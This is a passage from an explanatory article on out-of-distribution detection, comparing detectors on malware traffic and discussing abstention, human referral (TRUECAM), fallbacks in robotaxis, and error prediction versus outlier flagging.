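| 10% | 31% | 3% | 79% | 30% | 3% | 79% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 87% | 82% | 12% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 87% | 98% | 33% | 99% |
| 70% | 80% | 65% | 83% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

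At 10% the two detectors were practically equal, but at 50% GradBP was far better. On a second task, recognising eight kinds of application, ODIN rejected 92% of outliers at the 50% level, while GradBP rejected 84%. No single threshold or detector was best for both tasks.

In the paper's full results, rejecting 30% of traffic instead of 10% raises the false alarm rate by 13 to 15 percentage points for three of the four combinations of task and detector. Only the fourth matches the abstract, which states that the change may raise false alarms by less than 10%.

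The malware that ODIN missed was also the worst kind to miss, because the classifier labelled almost all of it harmless (659 of the 661 missed outliers at ODIN's best setting).

The rejection rates imply that about a quarter of the test traffic consisted of outliers, so roughly 70% of GradBP's rejections at the 30% level were correct. If only one input in 1,000 were an outlier, the same threshold would still reject 12% of ordinary traffic, and only 0.7% of its rejections would be correct.

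In another experiment with encrypted traffic, *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports that simplifying a network's training raised AUROC only from 91.9% to 94.9%, but cut the share of unfamiliar traffic that passed as familiar from 34.1% to 25.2%.

An adversary can choose inputs that look ordinary to a detector. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) warns that even new kinds of network attack may not look unusual.

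### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response to a flag is to abstain, or give no answer. This does little harm when the system can do without an answer, such as when later stages of a data pipeline need only the reliable part of the data. A self-driving car can't abstain while it is moving, because it has to do something in the next second.

Handing the input to a person works when that person has the time, the attention and the means to deal with it. Pathology can often meet these conditions. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes TRUECAM, a system that its researchers built around existing models for classifying cancers and published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. It refers a case to a pathologist when the model is very uncertain or the input is outside the model's scope. It has three functions:

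1. Detect inputs outside the model's scope.
2. Remove highly ambiguous regions of a slide.
3. Use conformal prediction to keep the rate of wrong diagnoses within an acceptable limit.

Conformal prediction applies the same counting argument to labels. In the simplest version, the developer checks what probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis on each of a set of held-out slides. Suppose it was at least 20% on 95% of the slides. For each new slide, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of 20% or more. With a small correction for sample size, the list includes the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time. If the model gives two lung cancer subtypes probabilities of 97% and 3%, the list contains only the first. At 70% and 30%, it contains both, and a pathologist should decide.

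This is why a system like TRUECAM needs an outlier detector as well. If somebody gives the lung model a slide of kidney tissue, no list of lung cancers can include the right answer, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The held-out slides must go through the same filters as the new ones, or the two groups will no longer be comparable.

PolyU reports that models were consistently more accurate with TRUECAM than without it in tests on lung, breast, brain and kidney cancers and on a task with 46 classes. But a system that refers its hardest cases to a doctor will be more accurate on the rest, so its accuracy means little unless we also know the share of cases it refers.

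A driver has much less time than a pathologist. Uber relied on its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calls such inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that nearly always works.

Remote staff also can't help cars that lose contact with them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so an event that makes many cars request help can also cut them off from it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for such failures.

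The third response is to fall back on a simple behaviour that is safe without the model's answer. The Volvo's own braking system could have been that fallback in Tempe. Even stopping, the obvious choice for a car, can block an ambulance if the car is in a junction, so the developer has to test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it.

A company can also fall back before any single input looks strange. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 because storms were coming. Its cars had held up traffic during floods the week before. Waymo needed only a weather forecast to make this decision, but passengers lost the service even on streets the cars could have handled. Sometimes a regulator imposes the limit, and KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)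 describes an order that followed the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### Handling changed inputs instead of flagging them

Li and colleagues object that under covariate shift, a model should often handle an input instead of flagging it. Developers design networks to give the same prediction when an object moves within an image or the image changes in other harmless ways, so using those predictions to detect such changes works against the design.

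The objection is sound when the model still performs well on the new data. If its accuracy is 95% on the old scanner and 94% on the new one, flagging every new scan wastes the doctors' time. But classifiers often perform badly on such data, as the full-spectrum tests showed, and a developer can't tell from the images alone whether a given model will.

For a lasting change such as a new scanner, measuring the model's accuracy on the new scans is better than flagging them one at a time. The hospital can have doctors label 200 scans from the new machine and check the model's results against those labels. This is enough to tell 95% accuracy from 70%, since the standard errors are about 1.5 and 3 percentage points respectively. The hospital can then accept the new scans, retrain the model or stop using it. An outlier detector is still useful because a sudden rise in flags can reveal that something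 has changed. It is also needed for strange inputs that arrive singly, which the labeled sample won't cover.

### Predicting errors instead of outliers

If a flag is meant to prevent wrong decisions, a developer could try to predict the model's errors directly instead of detecting outliers. Both approaches should flag inputs from new classes, because the model is always wrong on them, but the two differ on other inputs.

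| Input to a cat-and-dog classifier | Should an outlier detector flag it? | Should an error predictor flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | No | No |
| Ordinary cat, labelled "dog" | No | Yes |
| Blurred cat, labelled "cat" | Depends on the definition | No |
| Blurred cat, labelled "dog" | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Aeroplane, labelled "dog" | Yes | Yes |

Error prediction doesn't require deciding whether a blurred cat counts as an outlier. It is also easier to test, because developers can count the model's mistakes on ordinary held-out data. Softmax confidence, often a poor outlier detector, is fairly good at predicting errors. The traffic experiment shows that outlier detection and error prediction can overlap. When GradBP rejected half the traffic, the classifier's accuracy on the rest was 99%, slightly above the 98% it had before any unfamiliar malware arrived,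 so GradBP must have rejected some ordinary traffic that the classifier would have mislabelled.

But an error predictor learns from the errors in its training data. Mistakes on ordinary photos mostly involve ambiguous or unclear pictures, and they are little help in predicting how the classifier will behave when given a picture of an aeroplane. If the classifier is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, a predictor based on its confidence will miss those errors. Some users also want to know about outliers whether or not they cause errors. A laboratory that screens blood samples would want to know about a new disease even if the model happened to recommend the right treatment.

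When a system acts on its predictions, predicting its errors is closer to what the developer needs than detecting outliers, though an outlier score can help predict those errors. Neither would have been enough in Tempe, where the software also needed to slow down for an object it couldn't identify.
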